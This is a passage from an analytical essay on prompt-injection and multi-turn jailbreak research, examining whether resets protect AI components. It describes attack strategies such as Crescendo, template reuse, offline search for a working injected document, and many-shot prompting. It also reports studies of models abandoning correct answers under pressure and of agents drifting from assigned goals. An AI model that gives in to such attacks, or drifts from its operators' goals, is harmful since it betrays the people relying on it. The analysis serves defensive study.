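Every measured figure is lower than it would be if the tries were independent. The gap is very large for Opus 4.6, where eight independent tries would have been enough to reach 79%, but the attackers needed about 200.

The likely reason is that some targets are much harder to compromise than others. Suppose a benchmark has a hundred scenarios. If every attempt has a 1% chance of success, about 63 scenarios will be compromised after a hundred attempts on each. If attempts instead succeed 10% of the time in ten scenarios and never in the other ninety, the average success rate on the first attempt is still 1%, but after a hundred attempts on each, only those ten will be compromised.

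A mixture of this kind fits the Opus 4.5 results closely. If each try has about a 7.5% chance of success against 63% of targets and no chance against the other 37%, the expected success rates are 4.7%, 34.0% and 63.0%. Three data points are too few to show whether those 37% are invulnerable or would be compromised after thousands of tries.

The competition shows the same unevenness more directly. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of about 320 each. If every attempt had a 0.5% chance of success, about seven scenarios should have had no successful attacks, but 24 had none. Participants chose their own scenarios, and if they crowded into those where attacks were working, that would explain part of the difference.

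Unevenness among targets also affects how to interpret the hazard. For Opus 4.5, the hazard starts at 4.7% and averages about 0.65% per try between the tenth try and the hundredth. It can fall like this without any individual target changing, because the weak targets are compromised early and the later tries are mostly against strong ones, which a reset wouldn't make weaker. If the model instead got tougher under attack, a reset would return it to its weakest state.

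A curve can also rise faster than the formula predicts if the attacker learns from his failures. Suppose his chance of success is 1% on the first try and rises by one percentage point with each further try. After twelve tries, he has a 56% chance of having succeeded, compared with 11% if he had learned nothing.

In the competition, total successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so attackers as a group did not improve much. However, successes against some models rose sharply for a while, and for two of them, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, Dziemian and colleagues connect the jump with the discovery of reusable templates. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest family, which worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios with minimal changes.

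A benchmark that draws its attacks from a fixed list can't capture this kind of learning, because the fifteenth attack doesn't depend on the results of the first fourteen. An attacker who adapts could therefore succeed more often against Opus 5 or Astra than the 15-attempt figures suggest.

Some developers report a success rate per attempt even when the attacker had many attempts, which hides the difference between weak and strong targets. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each of several browser environments. Against Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of the attempts succeeded, and improved safeguards around the model reduced this to 1.4%. A rate of 1.4% could mean one or two successes in every environment, or seventy successes in one environment out of fifty. The first case would be far more useful to an attacker who needs only one success.

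### Searching for an attack and using it

A success rate within a hundred tries measures how long the attacker's search takes, but not how suddenly the compromise happens. For example, the first ninety-nine documents may leave an agent unharmed, and the hundredth may take it over in a single step.

After the search, the attacker has a document he can reuse. Dziemian and colleagues reran a selection of successful attacks on the models they had originally beaten. On the Claude and GPT models, the attacks worked again at least half the time. A typical attempt on Opus 4.5 had a 0.5% chance of success, so the search raised the attacker's chance about a hundredfold.

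The reruns also show that onset is partly random, since the same document doesn't always have the same effect on the same model. This is closer to the non-deterministic server error that Rodrigues and Liskov discuss than to the bug that the same request triggers every time. But a one-in-two chance is high enough to break the fault bound. If a document fools each of the four invoice reviewers half the time, independently, at least three of them give a wrong approval in 31% of attempts, and the payment goes through.

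Where the attacker searches determines whether the search slows the attack as far as the window of vulnerability is concerned. Suppose he can test his documents only by sending them to the company. If he sends five doctored invoices an hour, the 0.2% success rate per try measured for Opus 5 gives him about a 1% chance per hour of fooling a particular reviewer, the same rate as in the earlier example with hourly resets. The company can also slow him down by limiting how many invoices a supplier may submit. Each failed attempt leaves a suspicious document in the company's files, which someone may notice.

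If he can rent the same model, he can search for a working document at home before the window opens. The search may take him months, but the company's resets don't interrupt it, and from the company's side the attack begins with a document that already works. His success depends on how closely his copy matches the reviewers' setup. The participants in the competition had the real conversation in front of them. An outsider would have to guess the reviewers' instructions and tools, so a document that works on his copy may fail on the original.

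Premise 2, that an attacker can corrupt more than f components within any window, however short, is therefore most plausible for an attacker who has finished his search beforehand. Someone attacking a server can also prepare, by developing an exploit on his own machine. Preparing an attack on an AI component may take less work. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, so a success took about 200 attempts on average, and each attempt meant writing one passage of text and reading the reply.

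### Why failed tries need not add up

In these tests, each attempt starts from a clean context. The agent has no record of earlier failed attempts, so the model is in the same state on the thousandth attempt as on the first, though the attacker may have learned a good deal in the meantime.

An intruder in a computer network, by contrast, can often advance in stages. He may steal a password on Monday, use it to enter a minor server on Wednesday, and reach the payment system from there on Friday. Each success gives him a foothold for the next step, and if a step fails, he loses only his progress on that step.

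Suppose an attack has three steps and each works one time in ten. An attacker who keeps the progress from each completed step needs about ten tries per step, or thirty in all. An attacker who has to start over after any failure must get all three steps right in a row, which happens once in a thousand tries.

Scheduled resets can turn a gradual intrusion into a series of separate attempts. If the operator restores a compromised minor server and changes its passwords before anything valuable is reached, the intruder has to start again. Resets don't hinder an attacker who sends one hostile document after another to a model with a clean context, because the model holds no partial progress to remove and the attacker keeps whatever he has learned from earlier tries.

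This difference disappears if the agent keeps its context between documents. An agent that reviews a whole day's invoices in one conversation still has the morning's failed injections in its context in the afternoon. They might make it more suspicious of later injections or less resistant to them. The single-input tests don't show which, because participants had one turn and couldn't build on the agent's reply.

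### What a single-input test leaves out

A run in these benchmarks ends soon after the agent acts. The testers record that it made the forbidden payment but don't give it another fifty invoices to see whether it handles those honestly. The attack success rate would be the same whether the compromise ended with that one action or lasted as long as the hostile text stayed in the context.

The tests also cover one component at a time, so an attack success rate of 0.2% doesn't show whether four reviewers would fail independently or together. A document would corrupt two or more of them about once in 42,000 attempts if they failed independently, and once in 500 if they always failed together.

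Attack success rates also don't show how often a component will be compromised in ordinary use, because every document in the test is hostile, unlike most documents in ordinary use. Dziemian and colleagues point out that even a low rate can matter because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day, but the risk depends on how many of those inputs are attacks. At a success rate of 0.2% per attack, an agent that processes one hostile document a week will be compromised about once in ten years, while one that processes a thousand hostile documents a day will be compromised about twice a day.

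## Experiments on drift and pressure in long conversations

A chatbot that argues with a customer for an hour keeps the earlier exchanges in its context, unlike the agents in the single-input tests. Resetting it before it fails prevents failures only if its chance of failing at each turn rises as the conversation goes on.

Long conversations fail more often than short ones even if the chance of failure at each turn (the hazard) is constant, because they have more turns. To find out whether the hazard rises, researchers have to record the turn at which each conversation first fails, then divide the number of failures at each turn by the number of conversations that reached that turn without failing, which few studies do.

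### Arguing with a model that is right

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, measure how long a language model keeps to a correct answer when a user keeps challenging it. They put 700 questions from 39 subjects to nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. Whenever the first answer was right, a scripted user challenged it up to eight times, with messages drawn from a fixed set of eight. Some messages only express doubt, some suggest a particular wrong answer, and others apply social pressure, such as rudeness or a claim to expertise. The conversations contain 36,951 turns.

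The event they time is the model's first wrong answer. If T is the round in which it comes, the hazard in round t and the chance of surviving beyond round t are

h(t) = P(T = t, given that T ≥ t)

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

A hazard of 10% in every round, for example, leaves 43% of conversations sound after eight rounds. If a model is still right at the end, the analysis counts the conversation as sound up to that point and assumes nothing about later rounds.

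A model that gives in during this test has failed its task, but it isn't obeying an attacker's instructions. The closest case among the invoice reviewers would be one that correctly rejects a payment, then approves it because the supplier keeps disputing the rejection.

A model may also return to the right answer after giving a wrong one. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Firm or Fickle?*, introduced the questions and challenges that the timing study uses. In their tests, GPT-4o's accuracy averaged 71% over the eight rounds, with a standard deviation of only 1.6 percentage points between rounds. Either GPT-4o changed few answers after the first challenge, or it corrected about as many answers as it newly got wrong.

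### Three measures of drift

Li, Krishnan and Padman wanted to know which conversations were in danger, so they measured how far each one wandered. Software turned each message into a list of numbers, in such a way that messages with similar meanings get similar lists. The distance between two messages is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is zero for identical messages and around one for unrelated ones. They used it in three ways:

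- *prompt-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the user's latest message and the one before
- *context-to-prompt drift* is the distance between the latest message and the whole conversation so far
- *cumulative drift* is the sum of all the prompt-to-prompt distances up to that point

All three track the direction of the conversation, mainly through what the user writes. None measures how far a model departs from its own instructions, which is what drift means elsewhere.

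An abrupt change between prompts raised the hazard, with a ratio of about 4.7 for GPT-4o. If that ratio is for one full unit of distance, a jump of half a unit would roughly double the hazard. But conversations with more cumulative drift survived 1.4 to 2.6 times as long, depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that sudden shifts destabilize a model, while gradual drift is "genuinely protective" because the model adapts to it.

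The finding about sudden shifts may simply reflect which message the user has just sent, which the statistical models don't include. With eight fixed messages, there are only 56 ways for one message to follow a different one, so a large jump may just mean that the user has switched to a more effective message, such as one that supplies a wrong answer. *Firm or Fickle?* reports that accuracy stayed fairly stable when the user repeated one message, but dropped sharply for Claude and Qwen when the messages varied. That result fits both explanations, because varied messages bring larger jumps as well as more kinds of pressure.

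### Why cumulative drift looks protective

Cumulative drift can only grow as a conversation continues. Suppose each message is half a unit away from the last, and drift has no effect on the model. A conversation that fails in round three has a total drift of 1.0, and one that lasts through round eight has a total of 3.5. More drift would therefore go with longer survival, but only because longer conversations have more messages over which drift accumulates.

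Whether this explains the result depends on the statistical method. Li and colleagues used two main methods and take their agreement as evidence that the protective effect is real. The figures of 1.4 to 2.6 come from a survival-time model that summarizes each conversation's drift in one set of numbers. If those numbers cover the conversation only until the language model fails, they have this problem.

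The other method, Cox regression, compares conversations in the same round, so their length alone can't produce the effect, but it has a different weakness. If two conversations are both still sound in round six and have just had equally large jumps, the one with more cumulative drift has withstood larger jumps in earlier rounds, perhaps because the model was surer of that answer from the start. Hard prompt-injection targets are overrepresented among the survivors of early attempts for a similar reason.

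One statement in the paper contradicts the claim that cumulative drift is protective. The paper describes its high-risk group as the quarter of conversations with the most cumulative drift, and reports a median survival of 4.2 rounds for that group, compared with at least 7.8 for the low-risk group. If that description were right, the conversations that had drifted furthest would fail soonest.

The description is probably mistaken, because the median for the high-risk group varies from 4.1 to 4.6 rounds depending on the statistical model, whereas a group chosen by drift alone would contain the same conversations under every model. The groups more likely reflect the risk that each model predicted. This reading removes the contradiction but does not support the claim. To test the claim, researchers could randomly assign some conversations to wander and others to stay on one subject, then end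 them all with the same challenge.

### Does the hazard rise over eight rounds?

Li and colleagues describe the risk of failure as accelerating, but they don't report the hazard for each round. Their evidence is the error in their forecasts, measured as the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome. In the better models this error peaks around round four and then falls. In one it reaches 0.000 in round eight, which is hard to believe if the process has any randomness. The scoring may have excluded conversations that survived, in which case predicting failure for the rest would always be right.

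Their test of a warning system gives better evidence. Of its 140 conversations, 88 failed, on average in round 5.7. With a constant hazard, 88 failures within eight rounds would imply a hazard of about 12% per round and an average failure in round 3.9. The actual failures came later, so the hazard in this group must have risen.

The group is small, though, and it is unclear how it was selected. The full data must contain at least 4,000 conversations, and Li and colleagues held back a fifth for testing, so the test set should contain at least 800.

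If the hazard does rise this way, an early reset would help against this kind of pressure. A supplier who had argued with a reviewer for four rounds would have to start again with one that had no record of his arguments.

In each round, the warning system estimates the chance that the model will fail within the next two rounds, and it raises an alert when this chance exceeds a threshold. It alerted before the failure in 76% of the 88 conversations that failed, typically two rounds ahead, and raised false alarms in 19% of the 52 that didn't. A simpler system that used only drift caught 62% of the failures and raised false alarms in 32% of the conversations that didn't fail.

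An operator could use such alerts to reset a component only when it seems to be in trouble, as Hammar and Stadler's design does for servers. About 67 of the 77 conversations with an alert went on to fail, but most conversations in the test failed. If only one conversation in a hundred were going to fail, the same detection and false-alarm rates would make about 25 of every 26 alerts false. The system may also have had an unfair advantage. If it used drift summaries for whole conversations, its warnings partly depended on messages the user hadn't sent yet. Li and colleagues ran it on finished conversations, so nobody acted on an alert.

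### Drift that levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift doesn't keep growing as a conversation gets longer, and instead settles at a level. They compare the model under test with a stronger one, GPT-4.1, which sees the same conversation. At each point in a reply, both models assign a probability to every possible next token, or piece of a word. The measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of probabilities:

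D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y))

Here q(y) is the probability that the tested model gives to token y, and p(y) is the probability that GPT-4.1 gives to it. If the tested model gives "approve" 90% and "reject" 10%, while GPT-4.1 gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.37. It is zero if the two distributions are identical. A high value means that the tested model differs from GPT-4.1, which isn't necessarily a fault.

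They then model how the divergence changes from one turn to the next:

next D = current D + systematic change + random noise − effect of any reminder

If the systematic change tends to be downward when D is high and upward when D is low, D fluctuates around a stable level.

In one experiment, models rewrote a passage over eight turns under fixed rules, such as a formal tone and exactly three bullet points, while the user asked for changes that conflicted with the rules. In an example conversation, Llama 3.1 8B broke the word limit in turns two and three, then obeyed it again when the user restated the rules in turn four.

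The other experiment used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations about shopping and flights. The tested models played the customers, each with a goal and some restrictions. One customer, for example, gave its date of birth after being told not to. Average divergence stayed within a narrow band across the conversation. Reminders of the goal in turns four and seven lowered divergence by 6% to 12%, and an AI judge's rating of the replies rose by half to three quarters of a point on a five-point scale.

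Dongre and colleagues test their theory by fitting a straight line that predicts the change in divergence from the current divergence. They interpret a negative slope as a force that pulls the model back towards its level.

| Model | Reminders | Slope | Fitted level | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | no | −0.96 | 1.8 | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | yes | −1.25 | 0.6 | 63% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no | −1.05 | 14.8 | 49% |
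| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | −1.01 | 15.7 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | −1.43 | 20.4 | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | yes | −2.44 | 17.6 | 54% |

These slopes don't demonstrate a restoring force. If the divergence in each turn were an independent random draw around a fixed average, the value after an unusually high one would probably be lower, simply because the high one was unusual. Such a series has a slope of −1, and the line explains half of the variation. The fits for GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B without reminders match both figures almost exactly.

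The other rows are hard to reconcile with the theory. The fitted level for Llama 3.1 70B rises with reminders instead of falling. Llama 3.1 8B with reminders has a slope below −2, which would make the divergence swing more widely each turn instead of settling. Every rank correlation that Dongre and colleagues report with the fits is a value that seven points can produce, so each line also appears to be fitted to only seven points, the steps of a single eight-turn curve. GPT-4.1's divergence from itself should be close to zero, but the paper reports it as below 0.05 in one place and gives a fitted level of 1.8 in another.

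The finding that divergence doesn't build up over these short conversations is more convincing than the theory about why. It suggests a constant hazard. If each turn is an independent draw from the same distribution, the model is as likely to break a rule in turn eight as in turn two, and an early reset has no accumulated drift to clear. But Dongre and colleagues didn't time the first broken rule, so the constant hazard is an inference from averages. They also didn't test a reset, since a reminder restates the goal but leaves the rest of the conversation in the model's context.

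### Losing the thread by the second turn

A model can also go wrong with a cooperative user. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 complete instructions for tasks such as writing code and solving arithmetic problems, and split each into pieces. A simulated user gave the general request first and then at most one more detail per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 conversations, performance was 39% lower on average than when the user gave the full instruction at once.

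Most of this loss came from inconsistency between runs. Laban and colleagues ran each instruction ten times per model and setting. Scores near the top of the ten runs fell by 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled. Models often guessed at missing details, gave a full answer too early, and then built on that answer even when later details contradicted it.

In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Laban and colleagues split the same 31 instructions into two to eight pieces, one per turn. Both models got lost with only two pieces, and splitting the instructions further did not make them much less reliable. This suggests that the risk of getting lost is high at the first opportunity and lower afterwards, although the experiment compared conversations of different lengths and did not measure when the error occurred in each one. A reset after five turns would come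 too late to prevent most of these failures.

Laban and colleagues also tried two kinds of reminder on four of the six tasks. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| How the user gives the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, repeating all earlier pieces each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
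| One piece per turn, then all the pieces again at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In both the second and last rows, the model receives a message that contains every piece, but in the last row its context also includes the earlier conversation, with its own wrong answers. With that history, GPT-4o scores 14 points lower and GPT-4o-mini 18. So when a model has already gone wrong, starting a new conversation with all the details works better than repeating them in the old one.

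### Agents on long tasks

Eight-turn conversations are short compared with the work companies now give agents. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) had agents manage a simulated investment fund with orders to maximize profit. Over 30 steps, messages pressed the agents to favor the environment instead. They scored drift from zero to one, roughly as the share of the fund's money in the wrong stocks. The older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations.

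With no failures, the results show no rise in hazard. But each model had only ten runs of 30 steps, and zero failures in that many runs is compatible with a constant hazard of up to about 1% per step. At that rate, an agent would fail in about a quarter of 30-step runs.

The result changed when the newer models took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a 30-step run by GPT-4o-mini and had them continue for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Models that reason at length before answering resisted better, though only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to the original goal. Drift that builds up gradually in one agent can therefore pass to another at once when the second agent reads the first one's history.

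A model's own history can have a similar effect. In another test, Menon and colleagues had each model pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed its standing instructions so that the goal was to minimize emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the GPT and Gemini models switched immediately.

Menon and colleagues also had the agent minimize emissions for either 16 or 32 steps before switching to profit. Most models drifted more after the longer phase, but this may not mean that the hazard rises over time. Many of them bought the right stocks with new money but failed to sell the old ones. A fund may hold more old stocks after 32 steps, so the same failure to sell could produce a higher drift score even if the agent had become no more likely to go wrong.

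These effects also vary with the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to rank patients by insurance status despite pressure to rank them by medical need. Most models resisted this pressure for 45 steps. When the models took over from an agent that had drifted, only Qwen3-235B continued to deviate noticeably from the assigned ranking.

The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) describes failures on much longer tasks. In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business, sometimes over more than 20 million tokens of text. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop of confused behavior and rarely recovers. These breakdowns have no clear relationship to when the context window (the maximum amount of text a model can consider at once) fills up. A reset just before the window fills would therefore have no special advantage, though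 the hazard might still rise or fall as a run goes on for other reasons.

*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead describes an agent that drifts gradually through actions that each seem plausible, which would explain why a supervisor finds the drift hard to notice in time. The paper gives this description as the reason for building a system to correct drift, not as a measurement of how the risk changes from step to step.

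Agents on long tasks often summarize their earlier work to save space, and *The Horizon Gap* warns that these summaries can silently delete constraints. The hazard might then jump when the agent summarizes, regardless of how long it had been running. Restoring the original instructions after each summary would address that danger more directly than a timer.

### A hazard that starts high

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) reports the largest of these timing experiments, with 84,540 runs on eight mostly small or older models. The experiment adapted a psychology test in which children could eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could either take one point and end the run or wait. An agent that waited to the end received two points, and taking the reward early counted as failure.

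The agents failed in 17.6% of runs, and more than a third of those failures came at the very first step. The hazard was 6.2% at that step and averaged only about 0.7% at each of the remaining 19. The pooled figures hide three patterns:

- GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a nearly flat hazard
- Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 had a spike at the start
- Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small failed more often both early and late

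An early reset has much chance of preventing failures only for the last pair, and even for them it would bring back the dangerous first steps. The added risk can be roughly estimated from the pooled figures, assuming that every reset returns an agent to the 6.2% hazard of a first step. An agent that runs for 20 steps without a reset fails 17.6% of the time. It would fail about 30% of the time with a reset every five steps, and about 72% of the time with a reset before every step.

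That assumes the early hazard comes from being at the start of a run. It may instead come from a few kinds of agent that are likely to fail wherever they start. Bogdanov and colleagues told some agents that they craved the reward and told some to act as a child. Acting as a child multiplied the odds of failure at any given step by almost nine compared with acting as an adult. If the most impulsive agents fail at once and the rest are steady, resetting the steady ones makes no difference. Separating the two explanations would require resetting some of the surviving agents halfway through and leaving the others running, but Bogdanov and colleagues ran every agent without a reset.

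## Whether many turns do more than many tries

If an AI invoice reviewer approves a payment after a supplier has argued for it over ten turns, the first nine messages may have made the tenth more effective, or the supplier may have had ten chances and one of them worked. A reset would clear whatever the earlier messages left in the context, but it wouldn't stop the supplier from trying again.

### What each explanation predicts

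Suppose a fraudulent request works 5% of the time on a reviewer with an empty context. An attacker who makes ten such requests in one conversation, each with the same 5% chance, succeeds at least once 40% of the time. A second attacker sends nine preparatory messages that can't succeed by themselves but raise the chance that his tenth message works from 5% to 40%. Both send ten messages and succeed equally often, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the earlier messages made the reviewer easier to fool or were just extra tries.

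To find out, an experimenter could send the same messages to ten fresh copies of the reviewer, one message each. This keeps the number of tries fixed and removes the history. The first attacker would still succeed 40% of the time, but the second would succeed only 5% of the time, because only his last message can work and the copy that receives it hasn't seen the earlier ones.

A live attacker complicates the comparison between many turns and many tries because he reads each reply before writing the next message. His tenth message may work better because the context has changed or because he has learned what to write.

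*SoK*, a survey of multi-turn jailbreaks by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), includes experiments that separate some of these factors. Success depended more on how deliberately the attacker organized his aim across the turns than on matched increases in context length or the number of queries. The content and order of the messages therefore matter more than padding the conversation or repeating a request, which supports accumulation as an explanation, provided that accumulation means relevant content rather than length.

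### Five attacks under the same limits

Most studies of multi-turn attacks don't control for the number of tries. An automated attack may retry a message that fails, or abandon a conversation and start another, and its published success rate is based on the final result. The rate also depends on the judge, usually another language model, that decides whether a reply was harmful.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) ran five published attacks under common limits, testing each against four models on the same 159 harmful behaviors. The generous setting kept each attack's original configuration and allowed up to 50 exchanges with the model. The limited setting allowed at most ten exchanges and three retries per turn, with no restarts. Zhang and colleagues also rescored the results with three judges and counted a success only if all three agreed.

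The table gives success rates in percent for two of the models.

| Attack | GPT-4o, original settings | GPT-4o, limited budget | GPT-4o, three judges | GPT-4o, both controls | GPT-5, original settings | GPT-5, both controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 92.5 | 80.5 | 49.1 | 44.7 | 81.1 | 11.3 |
| X-Teaming | 87.9 | 71.7 | 72.6 | 59.8 | 56.6 | 25.2 |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 86.8 | 79.3 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 71.1 | 7.6 |
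| Crescendo | 74.2 | 79.3 | 64.8 | 67.3 | 24.1 | 18.3 |
| ActorBreaker | 64.8 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 19.5 | 35.2 | 10.7 |

The controls changed the ranking. On both models, Chain of Attack fell from first under the original settings to third with both controls. Crescendo, which steers a conversation toward its goal in small steps, rose from fourth to first on GPT-4o and from last to second on GPT-5.

Limiting the budget most hurt attacks that rely on changing course or starting again. Across the four models, ActorBreaker's success rate fell by 20 to 36 percentage points and X-Teaming's by 16 to 31, so a good part of their success came from having many tries. Crescendo's success rate never fell by more than about three points. It rose by five on GPT-4o, but that is only eight of the 159 behaviors, and chance could easily produce a difference that large.

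Crescendo's stability is what we would expect if its effect accumulated across turns, but it doesn't prove accumulation. Even the limited budget allowed ten exchanges, and Zhang and colleagues didn't compare these conversations with ten separate messages, each sent to a fresh copy of the model.

Zhang and colleagues' tests of the attacks' separate parts suggest that the attacker's learning also matters. When they replaced the part of Crescendo that writes the messages with its counterpart from another attack, success usually fell substantially. Changing the rules for revising messages and restarting had smaller effects. Crescendo and X-Teaming write each message after seeing the reply to the last one, while the other three attacks plan their messages beforehand. The researchers suggest that this difference may explain why those two did best.

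An attacker can also retry whole conversations. Zhang and colleagues compared repeated runs of Crescendo's single fixed strategy, which varied only through random sampling, with runs that each used a different strategy from X-Teaming's prepared list. The fixed strategy reached a high success rate within the first few runs. The varied strategies improved more slowly and ended at about the same level, so an attacker doesn't need a new plan for every attempt.

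Many turns and many tries also work well together. Zhang and colleagues combined Crescendo's way of writing messages with X-Teaming's rules for revising and retrying, and the combination beat both original attacks on 19 of 21 models.

### The same aims in one message and in several

*MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares single messages with conversations more directly. Its benchmark contains 10,389 scripted attacks of two to six turns, covering 2,665 distinct harmful aims. The scripts don't change in response to the model's replies, so their success can't come from an attacker adapting during the conversation.

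Song and colleagues had a different system write single-message attacks with the same aims. The multi-turn scripts succeeded more often, and the gap grew with the number of turns. In the five categories of harm where single messages did worst, six-turn scripts had success rates up to 44.8 percentage points higher. They conclude that prompts that look harmless in a single turn can become effective attacks over several turns.

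This is weaker evidence for accumulation than it seems, because a six-turn script contains six messages but counts as one try. If a single message works 20% of the time, six independent tries would succeed at least once 74% of the time, a gain of 54 percentage points without any accumulation.

The comparison also favored the scripts because Song and colleagues kept only those that had already worked well enough against a set of test models, and the single messages came from another generator. Some of the five categories may also have looked resistant to single messages by chance, in which case a second measurement of any kind would probably have shown a higher success rate. Sending each script's messages to separate fresh models would have avoided most of these problems.

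Even the overall success rates are uncertain. On a small DeepSeek model, one judge counted 83% of the scripts as successful on the first run and another counted 27%. Human raters agreed with the first judge in 77% of cases and with the second in only 13%, but the first judge also marked 60% of the harmless replies as harmful.

*MultiBreak* doesn't settle whether conversations beat single messages in general. *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2025) reports that the answer depends on the task and the model, but in its experiments later turns always revealed failures the first turn had missed. A developer who tests only single messages would therefore miss some weaknesses, even on tasks where conversations don't succeed more often.

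### When the successful turn comes

In *ADVERSA* by Owiredu-Ashley (2026), successes came early in the conversation, rather than late as we would expect if earlier turns prepared later ones. An attacking model tried to get five harmful replies from each of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with up to ten rounds for each reply. It succeeded in four of the 15 conversations, three times in the first round and once in the second. In the other 11, it failed in all ten rounds, and the target models settled into refusing.

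The hazard was therefore 20% in the first round, 8% in the second and, in this sample, zero after that. This decline resembles the pattern in the single-input tests, where targets varied in strength and the weak ones were compromised early, leaving the strong ones. It doesn't fit accumulation or a constant chance per turn.

With only 15 conversations, these rates are very rough. The attacking model may also have become less effective in later rounds. Owiredu-Ashley had trained it on single-message attacks, and during the system's development such models tended to abandon their objective in long conversations.

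*PsychJail* (2026) reports a similar pattern for an attacker that learned by trial and error. Its successful attacks took an average of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on which of four models it targeted. But it was rewarded more for succeeding early in training, so it had learned to succeed quickly when it could.

An attack that builds up to its request produces the opposite pattern. *Crescendo* can hardly succeed in the first turn, because the attacker hasn't asked for anything harmful yet. So when an attack succeeds depends on the attacker's plan as well as on changes in the model.

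According to *Not All Turns Matter* (2026), a model may refuse a request early in a conversation but comply with it after enough preparation, as accumulation predicts. The paper supports this by classifying the attacker's messages in successful and failed conversations, and finds that attacks typically begin with safe messages and become more harmful later. This describes how attackers arrange their conversations, so a firmer test would move one request to different turns and keep everything else the same.

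### A long history in one input

An attacker may be able to deliver the contents of a multi-turn jailbreak in a single prompt. Ha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *One-Shot is Enough*, took 537 conversations in which people had successfully jailbroken a model and combined the user's messages from each into one prompt, leaving out the model's replies. They tried three layouts for the prompt and compared their success rates with those of the original conversations.

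| Model | Original conversation | Single prompt, average of three layouts | Single prompt, best of three layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.5 | 78.5 | 89.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 67.0 | 61.6 | 70.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 87.7 | 95.9 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.5 | 86.4 | 95.5 |

Ha and colleagues emphasize the last column, in which the single prompt always does better than the conversation. But that column uses the most harmful of three replies, so the single prompt gets three tries and the conversation gets one. The average for one layout is higher than the conversation's rate on two models and lower on the other two.

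One prompt did about as well as a whole conversation, with 60% less text. Most of these attacks evidently didn't need the pauses between messages or the model's original replies. Some did depend on the exchange, such as those that respond to a refusal by telling the model to continue. The conversation also received the maximum harmfulness score more often in ten of the 12 comparisons with a single-prompt layout.

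The result doesn't rule out accumulation. A model writes its reply from beginning to end, so if it answers the earlier messages first, those answers are in its context when it reaches the last one. The earlier messages can still prepare the model for the last one, but within a single reply.

Many-shot prompting also delivers a long history at once. The prompt contains dozens or hundreds of examples of a behavior, often written as invented earlier exchanges between a user and the model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) used up to 128 such exchanges, in which the assistant answered yes-or-no questions in character, for example as a narcissist. They then measured how likely Llama 3.1 8B was to answer the next question the same way. The probability rose slowly with the first examples, then quickly,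 then leveled off. Anil and colleagues had found the same pattern in *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024).

The effect grows with the amount of context, but the attacker can send all of it in one message. An operator would then see the compromise happen at once, even though an experimenter who varied the number of examples would see it grow gradually. Limiting the length of a supplier's documents might hinder the attacker more than hourly resets, because it restricts how much context he can deliver at once.

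### Evidence that adds up smoothly

Bigelow and colleagues explain the slow start and sudden rise by treating the model as if it were weighing two hypotheses about how it should answer. Each example is evidence for the unusual character and against the normal one. The evidence adds up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two hypotheses. After N examples,

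L = b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log-odds before any examples, γ is the strength of the evidence, and α, between zero and one, makes each further example count for less than the one before. The probability p of the unusual answer follows from the logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−L))

For example, if b is −6, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, the log-odds are −6 plus the square root of the number of examples.

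| Log-odds | Number of examples | Chance of the unusual answer |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0 | 0.2% |
| −4 | 4 | 1.8% |
| −2 | 16 | 11.9% |
| 0 | 36 | 50.0% |
| +2 | 64 | 88.1% |
| +4 | 100 | 98.2% |
| +6 | 144 | 99.8% |

Each row adds two to the log-odds, but 76 of the nearly 100 percentage points by which the chance rises come from the middle two steps. After 16 examples, the model still gives its normal answer almost nine times in ten, but after 64 it rarely does. The chance reaches 50% when the evidence cancels the model's starting log-odds, which happens at (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α)) examples, or 36 here.

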